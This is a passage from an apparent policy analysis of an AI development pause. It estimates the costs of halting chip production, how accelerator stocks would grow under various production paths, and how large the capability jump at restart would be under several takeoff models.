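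The table also includes a power failure described in Toshiba's *Impact of Power Outage on Operations at Japan Semiconductor's Iwate Operations* (2022) and a recovery time for the 2024 earthquake from TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024).

| Plant | Cause | Length of stop | Time from the event to normal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan, 2024 | Earthquake | Hours for most machines | Within 3 days |
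| Japan Semiconductor, Iwate, 2022 | Power failure | Up to 3 days | 6 days (company forecast) |
| Kioxia and Western Digital, Japan, 2022 | Contaminated material | 2 weeks | Up to several months |
| Samsung, Austin, 2021 | Power and water cuts | About 4 weeks | More than a month |
| Renesas, Naka, 2021 | Fire | 29 days | 97 days |

### From weeks to years

The Renesas figures allow a rough estimate of how much output a plant loses after it restarts. The line produced nothing for 29 days. It reached 88 percent of its old output 44 days after restarting, and 100 percent after another 24 days. If output rose steadily between those dates, Renesas lost about 26 days' worth of production during the recovery, in addition to the 29 days lost during the stop.

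For a longer halt, let F be the normal monthly output, T the length of the halt in months and L the number of months that output takes to climb steadily back to normal. The total loss is

F × (T + L/2).

After a 24-month halt, a two-month recovery would add only one month of lost production, while a one-year recovery would add six. How much the recovery matters therefore depends on whether it takes longer after a longer halt, and none of these cases can show whether it does.

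These cases show that fabs can survive being switched off, and that a planned stop with the power still on should do much less damage than the Texas storm. But the affected companies kept their workers and went back to making the same products, and the rest of the industry was running normally and could send help. After a worldwide halt, many plants would need the same equipment engineers at once. Lithography machines could cause the longest delays. Industry insiders cited in Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake* (2024) say these machines take longer to recalibrate because chipmakers need help from the suppliers.

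Public accounts of an advanced fab restarting after more than a year idle are hard to find. An estimate of a few weeks to restart a line that was kept warm, and several months to restart one that was carefully shut down, seems reasonable, but it is based on much shorter stops.

### Lost sales

Nvidia's data-center revenue is about $430 billion a year at the rate of the quarter to October 2026, up from $356 billion at the previous quarter's rate, so the cost of a year's halt is rising quickly. If Nvidia still has 86 percent of the accelerator market and rival chips sell at similar prices, a worldwide halt would stop about $500 billion of sales a year.

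Adding TSMC's and the memory makers' lost sales to this total would count the same money twice, because Nvidia pays these suppliers from its own revenue. Nvidia's gross margin is 74.8 percent, so about $108 billion of the $430 billion covers the cost of its products, and most of that is owed to suppliers. The other $322 billion is gross profit, from which Nvidia pays for research and administration.

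If governments wanted to compensate the industry, they could replace all of those suppliers' income from Nvidia's data-center products for about $108 billion a year at October's rate. The suppliers would also spend less on materials and power during the halt. If Nvidia grew as planned, the $108 billion would roughly double in its next fiscal year. Compensating Nvidia's shareholders for lost profit would cost about three times as much as paying the suppliers and would not help preserve the factories.

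The next table covers all the products of four companies, including those that a halt on AI chips would spare. The last column is revenue minus operating profit, so it includes wages, materials, research and depreciation.

| Quarter to September or October 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating profit ($ billion) | Operating costs ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 115.8 | 77.5 | 38.3 |
| Samsung's chip division | 110 | 80 | 30 |
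| SK hynix | 79 | 63 | 16 |
| TSMC | 46.7 | 27.4 | 19.3 |

Samsung's figures come from Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026), and TSMC's from ANI's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026). SK hynix (2026) reports holding 98.7 trillion won more in cash than it owes in debt, enough to cover all its current operating costs for more than a year without any sales. But it plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders in 2026, and any of that still unpaid will reduce the reserve. Smaller suppliers may have much smaller reserves.

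Packaging accounts for little of TSMC's sales. If its share of revenue is the same as last year, the company's whole non-wafer business brings in about $26 billion a year, and CoWoS packaging is only part of that.

Equipment makers would lose sales if the halt also stopped manufacturers from expanding. TSMC spent $40.64 billion on plants and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Samsung raised its chip investment for the year by 62 percent, to 76.8 trillion won (about $57 billion), according to Mediafax's *Samsung avertizează că deficitul de cipuri AI se va agrava* (2026). Together they are investing about $110 billion a year. Some of that pays for buildings or plants that make other chips, but ASML and its competitors depend on the rest.

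South Korea would be especially exposed. Samsung and SK hynix make about two-thirds of the world's memory chips, and chips provided 99 percent of Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Samsung tiếp tục lập kỷ lục lợi nhuận nhờ làn sóng AI* (2026) reports that South Korea's central bank has warned that the country's growing reliance on chips could make any AI downturn more damaging. Taiwan faces a similar problem through TSMC, which earned 68 percent of its revenue from high-performance computing in the third quarter.

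### Why lost sales overstate the loss to society

A halt frees materials, electricity and some workers for other uses, but because profit margins are so high, this saves only a small part of the $430 billion. How the chips would have been used matters much more.

If governments had already imposed a use pause, new accelerators would sit in storage. Society would lose little during the pause if production also halted, apart from the upkeep of idle plants and the disruption to workers, and it would save the resources needed to make the chips. The main loss would come at restart, when developers would have fewer chips to use, which is what supporters of a halt intend.

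New chips could still run services during a training pause, so society would lose the value of those services if chip production stopped. Customers might value them at more than the chips cost. But companies buy chips partly to keep up with rivals. If none of them can buy more, each is less able to serve customers but doesn't fall behind. Their combined loss is therefore smaller than the total they would have paid for the chips.

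Others would gain some of what the manufacturers lost. Expensive memory helped push Samsung's own mobile division to an operating loss of 800 billion won in the third quarter. If a halt reduced demand for memory, phone makers would pay less for it. Companies that rent out existing accelerators could also gain, because no new ones would compete with theirs, but their customers would pay higher rents.

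Manufacturers might recover some sales after the halt. TSMC expected to recover most of the production it lost in the 2024 earthquake. That would be much harder after a two-year halt, since a factory that normally runs at full capacity cannot fill the missed orders without expanding.

### Skilled workers and the next manufacturing process

Keeping workers on the payroll would cost far less than the lost sales. TSMC's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show how it might cope in the extreme case that it lost every order for high-performance computing. The calculation uses the shares of production costs that went to depreciation and staff last year, and assumes that other production costs fall in line with revenue.

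| TSMC, $ billion per quarter | Third quarter of 2026 | Without high-performance computing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 46.7 | 15.0 |
| Depreciation | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Production staff | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Materials, power and other production costs | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Research, sales and administration | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Operating profit | 27.4 | 0.2 |

TSMC would roughly break even while keeping all its production workers and its whole research budget. An actual halt would be less severe than losing all revenue from high-performance computing, because that category also includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers. If production workers are divided between products in proportion to revenue, paying those who make high-performance chips costs about $1.6 billion a quarter, or $13 billion over two years.

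Paying idle workers may not be enough to preserve their skills. Workers with nothing to make lose practice, and some will leave for jobs with better prospects. Packaging and HBM workers are most at risk because their skills have few uses outside AI. Engineers whose production lines make phone chips as well as AI dies would stay in practice. Governments could let idle plants run small test batches and destroy the output, but inspectors would have to watch every batch.

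Investment would fall more than wages. In the extreme case, TSMC would still generate about $6.8 billion in cash a quarter before tax, because depreciation uses no cash. It spent $13.8 billion on plants and equipment in the third quarter, so it could keep investing at about half that rate without borrowing or using its savings, though it would have much less reason to expand.

A halt would also interrupt the learning that makes a new process profitable. TSMC's 2-nanometer process grew from 3 to 8 percent of wafer revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, and the cost of starting it up was the main reason the company's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points. Engineers improve a process partly by finding faults in the wafers they make, so they would improve it more slowly with fewer wafers. Some of this work could continue if the process were still used to make phone processors.

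HBM has no comparable second market. SK hynix began shipping HBM4 in large quantities only in the third quarter and expected it to become its main HBM product in the fourth. During a production halt, its engineers could still design HBM5 but would learn little about making it in volume.

The equipment makers may be the hardest part of the chain to restore. If TSMC stopped ordering EUV machines for two years, ASML would still earn some revenue from servicing existing ones, but it might lose engineers and specialist suppliers whom no other company could replace. Continued orders for phone-chip plants would reduce this risk. If a ban covered those orders too, the delay at restart would affect every advanced chip.

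### Whether output would be lower after the restart

A halt keeps new accelerators out of the installed stock, and it could also slow the stock's growth after the restart. Existing production lines would need time to recover, and manufacturers may not have built the new lines they had planned.

The missing expansion is likely to matter more. Suppose, in line with TSMC's forecast for its revenue from AI accelerators, that output would otherwise have grown by 50 percent a year. After two years it would have reached

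1.5² = 2.25

times its starting level. If the halt also stopped all expansion, factories would at best return to their old output, which is 44 percent of that. If growth then resumed at 50 percent a year, output would stay two years behind its former path.

A production halt could still allow expansion. Manufacturers could finish buildings and install machines during the halt, then restart with more capacity than before. Whether they did would depend on what they expected afterward. SK hynix cut its investment sharply in the last memory slump. In late 2026 it said that customers wanted twice as much HBM as it could supply, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). If its managers expected that demand to return on a known date, they would have good reason to keep building, but an open-ended halt would probably discourage them.

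High prices after the restart would also help the industry catch up. Buyers who had gone two years without new chips would pay more, and manufacturers could use the profits to expand. Better designs could raise the computing power from each wafer, so capacity in H100-equivalents might recover before wafer output did. These effects would take time. Samsung expects memory to stay scarce until 2028, partly because new fabs take so long to build.

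So a halt may slow AI development in two ways. Only the smaller stock of chips at restart would reduce the overhang, because the lower output afterward would limit only how many chips developers could add over the following months and years.

AI lines kept warm cost less to restart and preserve workers' skills, but they would also let accelerator production return within weeks, so governments may have reason not to keep every line in perfect condition. Letting the lines decay would slow the return by an unpredictable amount, and the damage could spread to suppliers that also serve phone and computer makers. Governments would have more control if they kept the lines in good order and legally limited their output after the restart, provided that the limit held.

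## How much hardware would accumulate

By the end of September 2026, chip designers had probably delivered accelerators with the computing power of about 40 million H100s. This figure is calculated from Epoch AI's sales estimates because the latest published total is older. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 16 million H100-equivalents in September 2025 and 20 million in December. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that year ended in September 2026, the total grew from 16 million to about 42 million H100-equivalents.

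Another estimate starts from the 4 million sold in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, designers sold another 19 million in the first nine months of 2026, for a total of 39 million. Both estimates use the same sales data, so their agreement only checks the arithmetic.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together supply most of the world's AI computing power. It converts their chips to H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds on 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPU v7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100s. Most estimates for individual chips could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

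The count includes chips that buyers have received but not yet installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have gone out of service, but most of the stock is so new that this probably makes little difference.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and any they rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts their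 share of the power used higher, at about 11.5 percent, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work.

The companies that build frontier models use less than half of the stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they were using 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million probably running. The rest served other cloud customers, smaller developers, and uses such as ranking posts and advertisements.

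A developer could therefore have more chips at restart, by renting them from other users, even if factories had made none during the pause. OpenAI was using about 11 percent of the world's running stock of AI chips. If it rented enough to reach 22 percent, its computing power would double while the world's stayed the same. OpenAI's share has already been growing with no pause in effect. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025 combined, much faster than the world total.

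### The 2025 forecast and the expected slowdown

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, predicted that the stock would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. He multiplied two rates. Chips would do 1.35 times as much work for their size each year, and factories would make 1.65 times as much chip area:

1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.23.

The second rate came from packaging and HBM capacity. Dean expected each to double every year, but divided the result by 1.2 because newer products are harder to make.

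So far the stock has grown slightly faster than Dean predicted. He expected 18 million by the end of 2025 and 40 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI counts about 20 million at the end of 2025, and the stock probably reached 40 million about three months earlier than he expected. The difference is well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

Growth has slowed since 2023, when quarterly sales were rising about sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. The data end in July 2026, before Nvidia reported any sales of Rubin. Large sales followed in the next quarter, so the lull may already be over.

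The case for a slowdown later in the decade is stronger. Dean himself expected a shortage of wafers to cut the yearly growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold after 2027. If designs kept improving at the same rate, total output of computing power would then grow 1.7-fold a year. Europe 2031 projects that growth will fall from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because ASML can build only a limited number of EUV machines. It forecasts about 370 gigawatts of AI data centers in 2031, whereas the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast reached 435 gigawatts in 2030.

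Computing power grows faster than gigawatts, because newer chips do more work per watt. In Dean's forecast, the power needed for one H100-equivalent falls by about 18 percent a year. At that rate, a 1.25-fold increase in gigawatts in one year would mean a 1.5-fold increase in H100-equivalents.

Money and construction time could also slow growth. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. Epoch AI doubts spending can keep rising so fast unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it.

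Growth by a factor of 2 to 2.6 a year seems reasonable for a pause that began in 2027, and by a factor of 1.5 a year for one that began around 2030.

### Four production paths through a two-year pause

Set the stock on the first day of a pause at 1, and suppose that it has been growing g-fold a year. A year earlier it was 1/g, so factories added

1 − 1/g

during the past year. With Dean's rate of 2.25, that is 0.56. If factories repeat the past year's output twice, the stock after 24 months is 1 + 2 × 0.56, or about 2.1. If output halves, it is about 1.6. If growth continues as before, it is 2.25², or about 5.1.

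| What factories do for 24 months | g = 1.5 | g = 2.25 | g = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output keeps growing | 2.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Output stays at the last year's level | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Output falls to half that level | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Production stops | 1, less retirements | 1, less retirements | 1, less retirements |

From 40 million H100-equivalents, the middle column would lead to about 200 million, 84 million, 62 million, or just under 40 million.

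The disagreement about future growth matters much only if output keeps growing. If output stays at the past year's level, the stock of chips can at most triple in two years, because it already includes that year's output. A cap on output would therefore prevent most of the accumulation, even if governments closed no factories.

These figures assume that every change happens on the first day, that no chips wear out, and that "the last year's level" means the average for that year. Output at the end of a year of rapid growth is well above that average, so if governments froze it at the rate reached on the day the pause began, the stock would grow to 2.6 instead of 2.1. Stopping production could also take time. If a ban covered only new wafer starts, the four months or more of output already in production would raise the stock to about 1.2 or 1.3 before deliveries ended.

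A training pause would probably come closest to the top row, because companies would still want chips to run existing models. A worldwide use pause would probably fall between the bottom two rows, depending on how long manufacturers kept fulfilling contracts or building inventory. If output stayed at the last year's level for six months and then stopped, the stock would reach about 1.3.

### Power and buildings

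Stored accelerators can't run until there are buildings with enough power for them. Dean's forecast puts power use at 550 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027, including cooling and other equipment. If output stayed at the last year's level, the extra 44 million H100-equivalents would need about 24 gigawatts, while the extra 160 million from continued growth would need nearly 90 gigawatts.

Companies are already building some of this capacity. Epoch AI's list of projects for the first half of 2028 includes Meta's Hyperion at 1.7 gigawatts, an Amazon site for Anthropic in New Carlisle at 1.9 gigawatts, and Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin at 2.3 gigawatts. A dozen sites of that size could house the chips if output stayed level, but continued growth would require about 45. Under a training pause, the owners would have good reason to finish the sites already under construction.

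A use pause would give them much less reason to build. Suppose construction stopped completely. Dean expected AI data centers to draw 29 gigawatts at the end of 2026. At 550 watts each, that would support

29 billion watts ÷ 550 watts ≈ 53 million H100-equivalents,

only about a third more than the 40 million he expected to be in use. If factories had meanwhile raised the stock to 84 million, about 31 million would have to wait for new buildings. Even reaching 53 million would mean replacing every older chip with a newer one before the restart.

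This calculation probably overstates how much power would limit installation, since some sites would be nearly finished when a pause began. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) finds that power was the most common constraint on new AI computing capacity in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production was becoming the tightest constraint in 2026. CNAS (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the same effect. Some data centers may therefore have room for more chips. Installation is quick once a building is ready. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install chips in the spring of 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

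### Old chips and new designs

The number of chips retired depends mainly on how long they last. Few chips are old because the stock has been growing so fast. If the stock had been growing 2.25-fold a year and every chip worked for exactly five years, a two-year production halt would reduce it by only 7 percent. If chips lasted three years, it would fall by 39 percent. Chips switched off during a use pause would probably last longer than chips that ran throughout.

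A three-year chip life is probably too short an assumption for a production halt, because it reflects competition from better designs more than failure. Epoch AI found that older generations of Nvidia chips usually make up less than half of the company's total computing power about four years after their introduction. Their share falls because newer chips add so much computing power, and the older chips may still work well. Without new chips during a halt, developers would have more reason to keep old ones running.

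New designs increase the stock on any path where factories keep working. The second row of the table holds output steady in H100-equivalents. If factories instead made the same chip area each year and designs improved by 35 percent a year, the stock would reach 2.8 instead of 2.1. With half the chip area, it would reach 1.9 instead of 1.6. A production limit set in wafers or chips would not account for this growth.

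Computing power can grow faster than the number of chips, even over a few months. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of the shipped TPUs doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because more of them were a newer model (Epoch AI).

Even a count in H100-equivalents may understate the gain. In one year, the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend on more than peak arithmetic speed, so a chip with faster memory can run more of them than another chip with the same H100-equivalent rating.

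### The slowest step

A factory that keeps running adds nothing to the stock if its product cannot be finished. If W, P and M are the numbers of accelerators for which the industry can supply logic dies, packaging and memory each month, output is

min(W, P, M).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are dies for 100 accelerators, packaging for 80 and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 70. Factories can complete only 70. If memory makers then move half their HBM capacity to ordinary memory, output falls to 35, even if TSMC makes as many dies as before. TSMC could store the extra dies, but they would become accelerators only after the restart, and only as fast as HBM production recovered.

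Memory makers' choices could therefore determine which row of the table applies in a use pause, since they can switch products more easily than TSMC's packaging lines can. Their share of the cost of an AI chip's components had also grown to nearly two-thirds by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

EUV lithography may become the slowest step in chip production by 2030. Europe 2031 assumes that about 700 EUV machines will exist by 2031. They could supply 780 to 870 gigawatts of computing capacity if they made only AI chips from 2026 onward. If they spent half their time on AI chips, they could supply 390 to 430 gigawatts, only slightly more than the 373 gigawatts in the forecast. Phone and computer makers would then be competing with AI companies for the same machines. If a pause reduced AI orders, more buyers would be ready to take the freed capacity, so less of it would go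 to making accelerators to stockpile.

### The computing path in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A involves far larger increases than any two-year pause. Davidson quotes its supplement in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* as saying that the stock grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. A rate of 0.7 multiplies the stock by 10^0.7, or about five, every year.

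| Period | Orders of magnitude | Growth in the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2030 to start of 2033 | 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 | about 130-fold |
| Start of 2033 to start of 2040 | 0.7 + 6 × 0.2 = 1.9 | about 80-fold |
| The five-year pause, 2035 to 2040 | 5 × 0.1 to 5 × 0.3 = 0.5 to 1.5 | about 3- to 30-fold |

Davidson rounds each of the first two results to 100-fold, for a total of about 10,000-fold over the decade. The second result depends heavily on the slower rate after 2034. It would be 20-fold at 0.1 orders of magnitude a year and more than 300-fold at 0.3.

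Most of the growth happens before the five-year pause begins. The stock of computing power grows about 1,000-fold between 2030 and the start of 2035, while companies are still allowed to train stronger models on it. It grows only another 3- to 30-fold after the ceiling on capability stops rising, an increase that would take about one to four years at 2026 growth rates. Davidson counts from 2030 because he wants to know how much faster an intelligence explosion would be than one before the deal, and that depends on all the computing power added since then.

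Early in this path, the stock grows fivefold a year, twice the 2026 rate. This is hard to reconcile with the forecasts of a slowdown, since Europe 2031 expects EUV machines to be limiting growth by then. If the stock instead grew 1.5-fold a year, it would be about 3 times as large by 2033 and 58 times as large by 2040.

Electricity demand gives another check. A starting point of 200 gigawatts for AI data centers in 2030 is probably low, given a forecast of 370 for 2031. If the chip stock then grows 126-fold (10^2.1) by 2033, and the power needed per H100-equivalent falls over those three years as much as Dean expected between 2024 and 2027, AI data centers would need about 14,000 gigawatts in 2033. That is roughly ten times Dean's projection for the entire power capacity of the United States in 2027.

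The 100-fold increase by 2033 would require either the AI-driven economic boom that Plan A assumes or chips that use far less electricity. If neither happens, Plan A would leave a much smaller stock of chips than Davidson fears, and fewer chips for the safety research that the plan's supporters want.

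## How large the capability jump at restart would be

Twice as many chips at the end of a pause would probably not make AI progress twice as fast, because research also depends on people, ideas, data and time. The research elasticity measures how much progress speeds up as computing power increases. At an elasticity of 0.5, researchers need four times the computing power to double their speed, while at 1 they need twice as much.

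### A one-year pause in Gan's model

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a single AI company during the takeoff period, which runs from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that surpasses top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At any moment, the company's progress is

speed = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε.

F is the capability of the company's best model, and φ(F) is how productive research is with that model's help. K is the company's computing power, x is the share of that power it spends on making models more capable, and ε is the research elasticity.

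The first factor represents AI helping to build its successor, a feedback loop that cars and warships never had. In Gan's scenario, research at the end of the takeoff period is ten times as fast as at the start, even with the same chips. Computing power doubles every six months, the elasticity is 0.5, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months if nobody intervenes. Gan takes the 18 months from the AI Futures Project and describes the scenario's numbers as judgments, not estimates.

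During a pause, φ(F) stays constant because the company trains no better model. K keeps growing because Gan assumes that no rule affects the chip supply. After 12 months, the company has four times its original computing power, so it can do research twice as fast as it could have at the same stage without a pause. As a result, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period delays the end of that period by only 5.2 months.

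The same equation shows what would happen if factories made fewer chips. The company has to climb through the same capability levels with or without a pause, so φ(F) cancels out of the comparison. What remains is the work that chips contribute. Because computing power quadruples every year and the elasticity is 0.5, that contribution doubles every year. If the company has k times its original computing power at restart, the takeoff period then lasts T months, where

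√k × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1 ≈ 1.83.

With k = 4, T is about 11.2. The other rows of the table use the chip stock that each production path would leave after a year. The 5.2-month delay comes from Gan, and the remaining figures are calculated from the equation.

| What factories do during a 12-month pause | Computing power at restart | Research speed at restart | Length of takeoff period (months) | Delay to its end (months) |
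|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output keeps growing | 4 | 2 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Output stays at the last year's level | 1.75 | 1.3 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| Output falls to half that level | 1.4 | 1.2 | 16.3 | 10.3 |
| Production stops | 1 | 1 | 18 | 12 |

Halting chip production would more than double the delay from the pause. Holding production constant would provide more than half of that extra delay without closing any factories.

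The table assumes that computing power quadruples every year again as soon as the pause ends, which is optimistic about how quickly factories can increase production. If they had held output constant during the pause, they would have to make seven times as much in the following year as they did during the pause. If they instead stopped production during the pause, then returned to their old yearly output and stayed there, the takeoff period would last about 24 months, six months longer than with no pause.

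The company's advantage from its extra chips also shrinks as it catches up. In the first row, it works twice as fast at restart as it would have at the same stage without a pause. By the end it is only 5.2 months behind its old schedule, so it has 5.2 months of extra chip growth and works about 1.35 times as fast. In Gan's scenario, most of the danger comes in the upper half of the capability range. The company takes about 2.9 months to cross that half without a pause and about 2.1 months with one.

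Slower growth in chips makes a pause more effective. At the 2.25-fold yearly growth that Dean forecast, the delay would be about 7.1 months instead of 5.2. The length of the takeoff period matters even more. A year's pause delays the end of takeoff by about 8.1 months if takeoff would otherwise have lasted nine months, but by only about 2.0 months if it would have lasted 36, because the company then has much longer to benefit from the extra chips. Forecasts of takeoff length span a far wider range than 9 to 36 months. Gan cites a set with medians from 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

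All of these delays refer to the end of the takeoff period. Its first advances still arrive a full 12 months late.

### Davidson's 25-fold and 600-fold

Davidson's estimates for Plan A are far larger. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he estimates that an intelligence explosion would be 25 times faster if the agreement collapsed in 2033 than if governments had never made it, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

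The AI Futures Project's estimate of a fivefold speed-up from ten times the computing power implies an elasticity of

ε = log 5 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.7.

Davidson applies a factor of five for each tenfold increase in chips. Under Plan A, chips grow 100-fold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040, which gives factors of 25 and 625.

With Gan's elasticity of 0.5, the same chips would make the explosion 10 times as fast in 2033 and 100 times as fast in 2040, so a year's progress would take about five weeks or four days, respectively. The result depends even more on whether factories could make that many chips. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year from 2030, an elasticity of 0.7 would make the explosion about 2.3 times as fast in 2033 and 17 times as fast in 2040, and a year's progress would take about five months or three weeks.

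At the same elasticity, the 3- to 30-fold growth in chips during Plan A's five-year pause would by itself make research only about 2 to 11 times faster.

At either elasticity, the effects of a two-year pause are far smaller than Davidson's figures. The next table applies both elasticities to the stocks calculated earlier for 2.25-fold yearly growth. It again assumes an 18-month takeoff period without a pause and normal growth after the restart.

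| What factories do for 24 months | Stock at restart | Research speed at restart, ε = 0.5 | Research speed at restart, ε = 0.7 | Takeoff period in months, ε = 0.5 | Takeoff period in months, ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output keeps growing | 5.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Output stays at the last year's level | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 13.5 | 12.4 |
| Output falls to half that level | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 15.2 | 14.5 |
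| Production stops | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 18 |

If output stays level or falls, the choice of elasticity changes the length of the takeoff period by about a month. The choice matters more if output keeps growing, but the takeoff period still lasts more than seven months.

Nobody has measured how much more chips would speed up research done mainly by AI. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the dispute over this. One side argues that smarter researchers can get more from the chips they have. Skeptics reply that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. If the skeptics are right, AI is less likely to improve explosively on a fixed supply of chips, but a stockpile would speed up research more. So people who doubt that software alone could cause an intelligence explosion have more reason to worry about chip production during a pause.

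### Evidence from a study of slower chip growth

No one has observed a frontier AI pause long enough to test these equations. The closest evidence concerns slower growth in computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study the "time horizon", a measure of AI ability that the research organization METR developed. An AI system's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months.

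Their model has two parts. First, the time horizon Y depends on the computing power C used for training, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C).

Second, researchers improve algorithms by running experiments:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here E is the computing power spent on experiments, λ measures how much those experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Computing power and time horizons both grew at steady rates over the period. Given this, the paper's model implies that if the growth rate of computing power halves, the growth rate of the time horizon eventually halves too.

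Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family's models vary in size but were trained by nearly the same methods, so differences between them mainly reflect training compute. If their model is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for both families. They fitted a single slope to 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. It explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after they allowed for different starting levels, or 95 percent after they also corrected for inefficient combinations of model size and training data.

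The fit is good, but the test is limited because it covers only two families, and for many of the points the time horizon was inferred from other benchmarks. It also tests the effect of training larger models, not of experiments on algorithms. The paper does not treat the result as decisive.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing power, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than on the old trend. These illustrations are from 2025 and the dates may already need revising, but they show how strongly progress depends on chips in the model.

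The model leaves out the main scenario that Davidson and Gan worry about, an intelligence explosion caused by adding AI researchers without adding chips, because it assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit the discovery of algorithms. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 60 percent chance that software progress would accelerate, at least initially, once AI could do AI research by itself. It estimates that software could then improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, although much of that range is guesswork.

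### What better algorithms would add

In Gan's equation, a company that does no capability research during a pause learns nothing it could apply afterward, so the equation omits the software overhang. Many proposals for a training pause would let researchers keep working on algorithms, and the resulting software overhang could be larger than the hardware overhang.

According to figures from Whitfill and colleagues, OpenAI's computing power grew at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizons, while algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. These rates imply that chips and algorithms contributed about equally to progress. As a rough estimate, a developer that doubled only its training compute would raise its models' time horizon by a factor of about 1.4, which is about half a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

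The next table estimates the jump after a two-year pause from these rates. It counts only the first generation of new models and gives the gain in months of progress at the 2019–2025 pace. The last column assumes algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year throughout the pause, which makes them about 12 times better by the end.

| What factories do for 24 months | Jump from chips alone | Jump from chips and algorithms |
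|---|---|---|
| Output keeps growing | 8 months | 20 months |
| Output stays at the last year's level | 4 months | 16 months |
| Production stops | 0 months | 12 months |

On these assumptions, software accounts for most of the jump even if chip factories keep expanding. If chip production stopped but research into algorithms continued unrestricted, AI would still jump by a year's worth of progress at restart. The jump would not take AI past the level it would have reached without a pause, because it would be smaller than the two years of ordinary progress missed.

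The software figures are probably too high for a production halt. In the study's model, if the computing power available for experiments stops growing, algorithms keep improving for a while, but more and more slowly. A halt would then reduce both the hardware and software overhangs. A use pause would reduce the software overhang much further, because researchers could run few experiments and would have to rely mostly on theory.

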